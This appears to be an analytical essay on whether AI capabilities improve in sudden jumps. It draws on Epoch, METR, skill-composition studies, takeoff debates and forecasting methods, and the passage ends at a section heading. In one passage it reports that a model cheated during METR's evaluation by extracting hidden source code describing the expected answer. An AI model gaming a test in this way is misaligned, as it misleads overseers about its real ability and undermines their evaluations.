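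The same objection applies to Okawa and colleagues. They considered the average score deceptive because it made progress look smooth, but their preferred score multiplies three probabilities, which makes a sharp rise more likely. The average is better for seeing that the ability is developing. The product is better for deciding whether the model can do what someone asked, since a small red triangle is no use to a person who wants a small blue one.

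Whole-task success may therefore be the right thing to measure when partial success is worthless or dangerous. A hacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a bank has not broken in. But partial success is often useful. If a programmer can check each step and correct the mistakes, an AI that gets 80 percent of steps right saves time, and it will become gradually more useful as it improves. Usefulness is more likely to jump when nobody can catch errors, such as when an AI works unsupervised for days.

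*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that the scoring objection does not explain every jump, because smoother scores remove only some of them. For example, when researchers train the same model several times and change only the random numbers that training starts from, the resulting models sometimes fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually with model size, because a growing share of the models has the ability. But a developer who can afford only one large training run would see this as a jump.

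Both sides can therefore be right about different cases. Where steady improvement in the steps explains the leap, as the measurement objection holds, tracking those steps can help forecasters. But people who have to deal with the results still face a system that usually failed at a task last year and usually succeeds this year.

### Learning to combine skills

A model that has two skills may still be unable to use them together. Yuan and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) tested this with invented functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a language model to work out each function's result separately. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train it to apply one function to the result of another.

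Yuan and colleagues tested the model on functions they had invented, so it could not have remembered the answers from the internet. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not practiced together, and then to combine more than two. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Ordinary training to predict the next word, using the same material, produced none of these results.

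*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. Each training problem joins two ordinary problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Each test problem joins three. The table compares models trained on joined problems with models trained only on the original ones.

| Parameters in the model | Original problems only | With joined problems |
|---|---|---|
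| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

All four models improved on three-part problems, although none had practiced on them. Models trained only on single problems could already solve many three-part problems, so the ability to combine was already present. The improvement also need not reflect a new skill. If the three parts are equally hard and independent, the smallest model's rise from 40 to 69 percent requires its success on each part to rise only from 74 to 89 percent. *Composition-RL* suggests that joined problems may teach models to recombine skills, and may also reward careful intermediate work, since a wrong first answer leads to a wrong second one.

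Practicing skills separately seems to be much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought models above 69 percent on individual mathematical skills, but these gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials brought no improvement on problems that needed both. *OMEGA* concludes that models trained on separate skills can learn to combine them only if the skills are closely related and the training reinforces them enough.

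How well a model combines skills also depends on how the parts fit together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and could build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 4) × (7 − 2) first, and kept struggling with expressions whose complicated part comes last, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

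These experiments suggest that combining skills is partly a skill of its own, and that models can learn it from a modest range of examples and then use it more widely. In this research, it is the most promising candidate for a missing piece that could cause a sudden jump, since a model with 20 skills that learned to combine any two of them would gain up to 190 new pairs at once. But the evidence so far points to more gradual improvement. Models could already combine some skills before the special training, they got better at it over time, and they did much better with some combinations than others.

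### What experiments can't yet test about AGI

AlphaGo, Rainbow and AlphaFold 2 are a poor guide to how often combining AI components produces a large gain, because all three were successes. Their developers chose components that seemed likely to work together, and researchers seldom publish combinations that achieve nothing. These examples also cannot show what would happen if someone added a component that has not been invented yet.

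Ablations can also exaggerate how much a field would have suffered from missing one idea, because researchers who never had the idea might have put more work into alternatives. If DeepMind had not thought of a value network, it would probably have spent more effort on rollouts, and AlphaGo might have played better than the version with the value network removed.

The tasks were also narrow. A component that adds nothing in Atari games might be essential for running a company. Long-term memory is an obvious example, because a Go program can play just as well without remembering earlier games. None of these systems could use its new strength to do AI research, so the experiments leave out the feedback that Yudkowsky considers most important.

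A more relevant experiment would test a general AI system on many kinds of work, with every combination of the abilities people think AGI needs, such as memory, planning and learning on the job. The number of versions to test doubles with each added ability, so three abilities require 8 versions and ten require 1,024. Testing them all would be feasible only with small models, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, results from small models may be misleading about the combinations that matter most.

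## Did AI progress jump between 2024 and 2026?

Small experiments may miss the most important combinations, but between 2024 and 2026 the leading laboratories tried one at full scale. They took large language models that had learned by predicting text, used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length in writing, and ran them as agents. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours.

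### Parts that already existed

In 2023, a well-informed forecaster could have listed the developments that were later combined. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 how much a model could learn from predicting text. AlphaGo had learned partly by reinforcement learning, and in 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of answers to make ChatGPT more helpful. Also in 2022, researchers at Google found that large models solved more mathematics problems when a prompt led them to write out their steps. In 2023, hobbyists used a program called AutoGPT to run GPT-4 in a loop with tools, though it often got stuck.

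OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. It trained them by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers, which taught them to use long written reasoning much better than prompting alone could. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that capability gains increasingly come from such work after a model's initial training. They also credit "inference-time scaling", which lets a model use more computing power to write intermediate steps before it answers.

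There was reason to expect a large gain from combining written reasoning with agents. Models had a great deal of knowledge by 2024, but a model that cannot detect its own mistakes will fail at long tasks regardless of its knowledge. However, crude versions of both were already in use. According to the earlier account of when adding a last part causes a jump, this should have kept the jump fairly small.

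### A small step and a steeper slope

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. The line for models without reasoning rises by about 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by about 14.

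The second line also starts higher. In mid-September 2024, it is at 137.3, while the older line is at 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' method gives a similar result. o1-mini's score of 136.6 beat the previous record by 6.6 points, or just over a year of progress. Subtracting the twelve weeks since that record leaves a discontinuity of about ten months.

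Nobody could have been sure of the break when o1-mini came out, because its score was still within Epoch's 90 percent range for the next model on the old trend line, which reached about 137.7. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the range's upper limit of about 139.

Most of AI's lead over the old trend built up later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had set a record of 174. If the old line had continued, it would have reached about 146 by then. The lead of nearly 28 points divides as follows:

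| Source of the lead over the old trend | Points | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Step when reasoning models arrived | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Steeper slope since then | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Fable 5.2's score above the steeper line | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 27.6 | 4.3 |

These figures are rough. Epoch changed its method of calculating the index in November, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. *The Epoch Brief* lists GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, at 169 points, but Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists it at 166. The old pace is also uncertain. If it was 8 points a year instead of 6, the total lead falls to about three years.

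Fable 5.2 might be the start of another acceleration, but its score is only at the edge of the 90 percent range for the steeper line, and Bogaart and colleagues call it one data point. Records had also stalled shortly before it, with no model in Epoch's September data beating Claude Fable 5, released on June 9. By September, the record was nearly three points below the line.

Under AI Impacts' later standard, a discontinuity is "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress, and nothing here comes close. That standard is very demanding for a field that moves this fast. The index rose by 48 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2, which is about seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. Even if that entire rise had happened in a single day, it would not have met the standard.

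### Was it reasoning that broke the trend?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by fitting each to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the following six months. It used four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests, and a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML. On the first three, two separate lines described the data best, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But on any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so the data do not rule out an acceleration without a jump.

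The date of the break is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, when the pace went from about 8 points a year to about 15. That was five months before OpenAI released any reasoning model. Epoch also warns that, within a few months, developers trained models more heavily with reinforcement learning, had them write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power for each answer. A trend line cannot separate the effects of these changes.

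Some pairs of models in Epoch's table come closer to an ablation. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model. The reasoning version scores 144.8 and the other 139.0. The gains of 6.6 and 5.7 points equal about twelve and eleven months of progress at the old pace. In both pairs, the 90 percent ranges of the two scores do not overlap. Reasoning training therefore seems to have added roughly a year of progress when a developer first used it, which fits the size of the step. These pairs do not explain why progress stayed faster afterwards.

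WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Perhaps reasoning models need tools and more attempts before they improve faster, in which case these developments are complements. Epoch suggests instead that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so the speed-up may be smaller in other fields.

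### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully in half of its attempts, does not depend on how anyone weights different tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI. How long the experts took strongly predicted whether the AI would succeed.

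| Period | Time for task length to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average to 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The first three doubling times come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that AI would be able to do eight-hour tasks by August 2025 if laboratories greatly expanded reinforcement learning and their largest training runs succeeded. Laboratories did expand reinforcement learning, and progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, but there was no very large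 jump.

Epoch dates the acceleration in task length to October 2024. If task length has doubled every four months since then, instead of every seven, it would have doubled about six times by November 2026 instead of between three and four. That would put AI about 19 months ahead of the old trend. The capability index gives a lead of three or four years, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the measure.

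Measuring AI by task length can also distort the pace of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady rise in ability would look like a burst of progress as models passed through that range, followed by a slowdown. This effect may account for some of the acceleration in 2024 and 2025, but it cannot explain why the fast doubling continued once tasks took many hours.

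AI capabilities have also become harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

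METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and AI did much worse on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

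*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam extrapolates from the capability index to a task length of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate in September 2026. His estimates for real tasks, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google, are about 12 and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated length is 133 and 177 times as long. The comparison depends on his conversion between two measures, and some of the tasks that employees give AI may be impossible. Still, it suggests that there is even less evidence of a jump in usefulness at work than of one in test scores.

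### Two tests that leapt

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In March, when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every puzzle and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

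The surrounding software therefore added nearly 30 points to the same model, and the gain might have been larger if scores were not capped at 100 percent. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent and beat Astra, so the ranking of models can also depend on the software around them. Testing whether model and software are complements would take a fourth score, from one of the March models on the adapted setup. A score near zero would mean that the software helps only a strong model, while a score of 30 percent would mean that the two gains add up.

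This rise cannot be expressed as a number of years of earlier progress. The test was new and the first scores were close to zero, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, has a slightly longer record. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version in September 2026. Over roughly the same 14 months, the best score on the broad index rose by about 19 to 21 points, a gain that would take 16 to 18 months even at the faster pace. So AI improved unusually quickly in that period, but by far less than the mathematics scores suggest.

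Scores can leap in this way while ability rises smoothly, and Epoch's method shows how for FrontierMath. It models the chance of solving a problem as

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If ability rose steadily and all the problems were equally hard, a rise from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months would include a climb from 20 to 80 percent in under six. An observer would see a long period of failure, a few months of astonishing progress, and then a finished test.

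Running many agents at once can also produce a jump in results. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The run resembles a hardware overhang in that it fit about a hundred years of agent time into less than four days.

Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly gave groups of ordinary coding agents a field of research and told them to make progress, without supplying any scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, the agents produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimated a full review would take them months. Some of the results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months by then. These researchers saw a leap when they tried a simple procedure, but it relied on an ability the models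 already had.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A steeper trend would matter more if AI were causing it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether it was. Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

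The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

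Epoch's public scores support the overall figure. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2, they gained about 24 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. If the second period ends at Fable 5 in June 2026, the ratio is 1.7, so the result does not depend on the latest model alone.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. Coding agents were not yet good enough for anyone to credit them with the first acceleration, so the second may also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic benefited from later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks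 causes other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if reinforcement learning was the cause, its benefits took more than half a year to show.

A faulty scale could exaggerate the bend in either company's curve, but it does not easily explain both bends, which came at different dates and different scores. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal steps, as a thermometer does, so a bend in the curve may be a fault in the scale. If the index stretched at some level, every company's curve would bend at about the same score. OpenAI's bent in the 130s, while Anthropic's passed through the 130s and bent nearer 150.

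dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and suggested that it shows a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected the idea of a jump with no change in slope. A jump and a steeper slope together fit the points well, but there are few points, and a larger model is a much more ordinary explanation than a new ability.

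Even Anthropic seems to have been unsure how fast its own research was moving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company's public report in August described AI as having sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

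Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organization. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

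Both statements can be true if new ideas are getting harder to find. AI's help might then be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The two may also describe different periods, since the interview came more than a month later.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute are usually too high. This agrees with METR's view that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It also matters because Shah and colleagues measure a jump relative to computing power, data and research effort. If developers used less computing power than outsiders assumed,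 progress per unit of computing power was faster than the usual graphs show. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so developing better algorithms took computing power too.

If METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research, but the feedback is not yet close to running away. In a simple model where AI multiplies people's own progress by 1/(1 − k), progress runs away when k reaches 1. Counting 80 percent of the gain from a 1.9-fold speed-up gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a k of about 0.42. With the lower estimate of 1.4, k is about 0.24. Both figures assume that AI gave almost no help before October 2025, and a single estimate does not show how quickly k is rising.

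### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected

AI progress between 2024 and 2026 looks more like a faster trend than a jump. The step in 2024 equaled less than a year of progress, and the rate then roughly doubled. Martin counts a sharp change of rate as a discontinuity, so by his definition there may have been one, though it was small compared with the break in the airspeed record in 1956.

This is close to what Christiano's view implies for a crowded, well-funded field. Crude versions of reasoning and agents came first, and rivals soon caught up. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and it scored higher on Epoch's index. If METR's account of Anthropic is roughly correct, mediocre self-improvers have also been at work for months. Yudkowsky had suggested that they might appear only days before great ones.

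Other parts of the record fit Christiano's expectations less well. In 2021, he expected that innovations worth a quadrupling of computing power would become very surprising within a few years. Before reasoning models arrived, leading developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold each year while also improving their algorithms. An innovation worth a year of progress at that pace was therefore probably worth more than a quadrupling. Part of the gain from reasoning models came from using more computing power for every answer, but an innovation of this size should still count as a surprise.

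His revenue test also weakly favors a slow takeoff. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Explosive growth had not begun, so by his reckoning the odds shift threefold toward a slow takeoff. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But most of that acceleration arose because Anthropic, which was already growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total. World output, the measure Christiano chose, is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years.

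Yudkowsky's view is harder to test against these two years because he expected to extrapolate the same trends as Christiano until shortly before the end. He did expect more algorithmic gains as large as the transformer's, and reasoning models may be one. The 2024 step is evidence against the idea that every important new part will set off a jump. It is much weaker evidence about a part that AI still lacks, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, because developers would now be adding it to a far stronger system than the one they added reasoning to in 2024.

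## Can a jump be forecast before anyone knows how AGI works?

Nobody has built an AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, so nobody can measure how far such an AI would surpass the AI of 2026. Martin thought that every argument for or against a jump has this problem, because each is a prediction about how AGI will work. If he is right, Christiano's belief that a crude AGI would still be useful is as much a guess about AGI's design as Yudkowsky's belief that it might do almost nothing.

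Bensinger's comparison with the atomic bomb shows why such disputes are hard to settle. He imagines two people in the early twentieth century who know nothing about the bomb itself. One pictures "TNT 3.0" and the other a small Sun, and each bases an answer on that picture.

In 1903, the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive decay releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical reaction. The novelist H. G. Wells drew on this kind of physics in *The World Set Free* (1914), in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities. Wells had the right source of energy three decades early, but his bombs go on exploding for weeks because radioactive materials release their energy slowly.

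The small Sun is misleading in the same way. Kilogram for kilogram, the Sun gives off far less heat than a human body, and it shines brightly only because it is huge. A forecaster in 1914 could therefore have known roughly how much energy a bomb might contain without knowing whether that energy would come out in a microsecond or a month. That depended on the chain reaction, which Szilard did not think of until 1933. Similarly, the human brain shows that general intelligence can achieve a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence of how suddenly AI will get there.

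### Predicting an invention without making it

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Old Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel, so it is no longer a future invention.

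By the same reasoning, anyone who could fully explain how the last piece of AGI works would already have that piece. But people can often say what an invention will do long before they know how it will work. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, since many of them wanted one. Szilard knew that he needed an element that releases two neutrons for each one it absorbs, years before anyone identified such an element. Patel likewise named continual learning as a missing ability without knowing how to build it.

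People can also predict some quantities without knowing the design. For decades, chip makers forecast how many transistors would fit on a chip before they knew how to make them that small. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say this success is partly misleading in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. They quote Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, as saying that it became more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't follow the trend. An industry can commit itself to a steady pace in this way more easily than to a sudden discovery.

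A forecast of a jump depends partly on things people can already see, such as which abilities AI lacks, how many people are working on them and how much computing power is available. It also depends on whether the design makes a crude version of the missing ability useful. So Martin is right about Christiano and Yudkowsky's main disagreement. But he goes too far in saying that any reason for a forecast requires a prediction of how AGI will work. For example, Christiano's argument that a crowded field uses up easy gains early is mostly about how people search.

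### Base rates and how to update them

The simplest method starts with how often other technologies have jumped and then adjusts for evidence about AI. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5 percent, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely if a jump is coming as if one isn't. The odds become 3 to 19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14 percent.

The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and strengths of evidence. The 14 percent row starts from the share of historical progress that AI Impacts traced to large jumps, and the 25 percent row starts from a figure that Bensinger considered reasonable.

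| Starting probability | Evidence 1.2 times likelier | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 14% | 16% | 33% | 62% |
| 25% | 29% | 50% | 77% |

A forecaster can choose a starting probability without any theory of AGI, but without one, it is much harder to judge how strongly a piece of evidence favors a jump. For example, someone who thinks of intelligence as a chain reaction might say the gap between humans and chimpanzees is ten times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. Someone who thinks changing selection pressures explain the gap might say 1.2 times. If both start at 5 percent, the first ends at 34 percent and the second at 6 percent, although they agree about the history of technology and the facts of evolution.

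A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each three times as likely if a jump is coming as if it is not, would raise the probability of a jump from 5 percent to 32 percent. But the gap between humans and chimpanzees and the claim that the brain has a simple core of intelligence are both arguments from human brains, so a forecaster who has already counted one should give less weight to the other. Even a well-chosen probability does not identify which combination of developments would cause the jump.

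### Extending a trend

Forecasters can also extend a graph of past progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that this method assumes progress will continue as before, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It still gives people an expectation they can use to recognize a jump, and it sometimes works well. In early 2026, they noted that AI agents would be able to do week-long projects by the late 2020s if the length of tasks kept doubling every seven months, and might do so by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster recent pace continued. By November 2026, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the faster trend was the better guide. A forecaster who used the slower trend would have been wrong by a year or more, even though no jump had occurred.

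Even a good extrapolation can miss a jump. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would surpass the best human players in four years. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes that Yamashita was only one year off, while the designer of the Go program Crazy Stone had expected it to take much longer. But progress slowed in the years before AlphaGo, and Brundage thinks that anyone who redid the calculation shortly before AlphaGo would probably have chosen a later date. He also argues that forecasters should have expected programs to rise above a trend set by small teams once a large company supplied more people, data and hardware. Following this advice requires predicting changes in effort as well as in results.

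For AI as a whole, Bengio and colleagues found current trends consistent with continued improvement, but thought progress before 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. More than 100 experts advised them, so the wide range does not seem to come from a lack of expertise.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people will be able to draw a smooth curve through the arrival of AGI afterwards, but they doubt that anyone can identify the curve in advance or that it will measure what matters most. Yudkowsky imagines a survivor who fits a hyperbola to a chart that includes the final three years and concludes that everything happened on trend. MacIntyre similarly says that unpredictable events may still be explainable.

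Gradualists have a matching complaint that among many measures of progress, a few will always show a jump, often in something nobody cared about. If forecasters watch 20 independent measures and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a meaningless jump, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Naming the measure beforehand reduces the problem for both sides, but Yudkowsky's objection would still apply if nobody has yet thought of the right measure.

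### Partial knowledge of how AGI works

Frisch and Peierls forecast the bomb before anyone knew its full design, because they had measurements of uranium and a theory that connected those measurements to a threshold. AI researchers have tried to find a similar starting point in computing power. Sarma and colleagues describe two influential models. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model used the human brain to estimate how much computing AGI would require, and gave a median date of around 2050. Later analyses using newer trends give dates around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI doing AI research. In it, AI might go from slightly speeding up research to replacing human researchers within a few years.

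Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. If that continues, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast by only four or five years. If growth slows, the same error could move it by decades. Sarma and colleagues also object that the forecast assumes a link between matching the brain's computing power and having AGI.

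These models have a more basic limitation when used to predict a jump. Even if a forecaster knew exactly how much computing power the first AGI would need, she would not know whether an AI with half as much would be nearly as capable or almost useless. Frisch and Peierls could answer the equivalent question about uranium because their theory implied that a sphere just below the critical size would not explode.

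A list of what AI can and cannot do has a similar limitation. Sarma and colleagues write that a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. They suggest that the study of AGI may be what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have not agreed on the right questions or on what counts as evidence. If so, more data might not settle the argument, just as better measurements of TNT would not have helped Bensinger's two people.

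Forecasters can still make useful conditional predictions. For example, Sarma and colleagues say that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Those would be signs of fast progress. A sign of a missing gear would involve a particular ability, such as long-term memory. If adding even a crude version to a strong model greatly improved its work in many fields, developers would have reason to expect large gains from a better version. They would learn this before AGI existed, but only after building part of it.

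### Early signs in weaker models

Researchers can also look for signs of an ability before any model has it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict how good a model must be before it begins to succeed at tasks on which no available model does better than chance.

Their method depends on fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on a particular task. A fine-tuned model can begin to succeed at a task while an equally strong ordinary model still fails. The method has four steps:

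1. Collect copies of a small model from different points in its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples of the task.
3. For each number of examples, find how good the original model has to be before fine-tuning raises its score above the minimum.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points and extend it to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This predicts when an ordinary model will begin to succeed.

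They describe a model's score on a task as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, B is the minimum score, A is how fast the score rises and E is the level of error at which the rise begins. With D training examples, they model E as k(log D)^α + C, and they estimate k, α and C from the experiments.

Snell and colleagues used only models with 3 billion parameters to predict when larger models would begin to succeed on four tests, and all four predictions were correct within the margin they had set. They then checked how early they could have made each prediction. They needed about a quarter of the computing power that went into the first successful model for the tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and about half for the tests of common sense and grammar.

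If training compute grows four- to sixfold a year, a fourfold lead gives developers nine to twelve months of warning, and a twofold lead gives five or six. Better algorithms would shorten these periods. The successful predictions were also about models that already existed. For a harder programming test that no LLaMA 2 model could do, Snell and colleagues predicted that success would begin at around 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

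The method has a more serious weakness when a jump comes from a new combination. Somebody must first name the task and supply examples of it. Fine-tuning may then reveal an ability the model almost has, but it cannot show what the model would do with a component nobody has built. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may fail for models with a different design or training method, and that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

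Later work has made other predictions from small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a comparison of 25 training datasets in which results on several well-known tests were more than 80 percent predictable from models that used 0.01 percent of the final computing power. The researchers made these predictions by measuring how much probability a model gave to its answers, a smoother measure than whether the answers were right. Such predictions help a developer choose between datasets, which is easier than foreseeing a new ability.

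### A warning from inside the model

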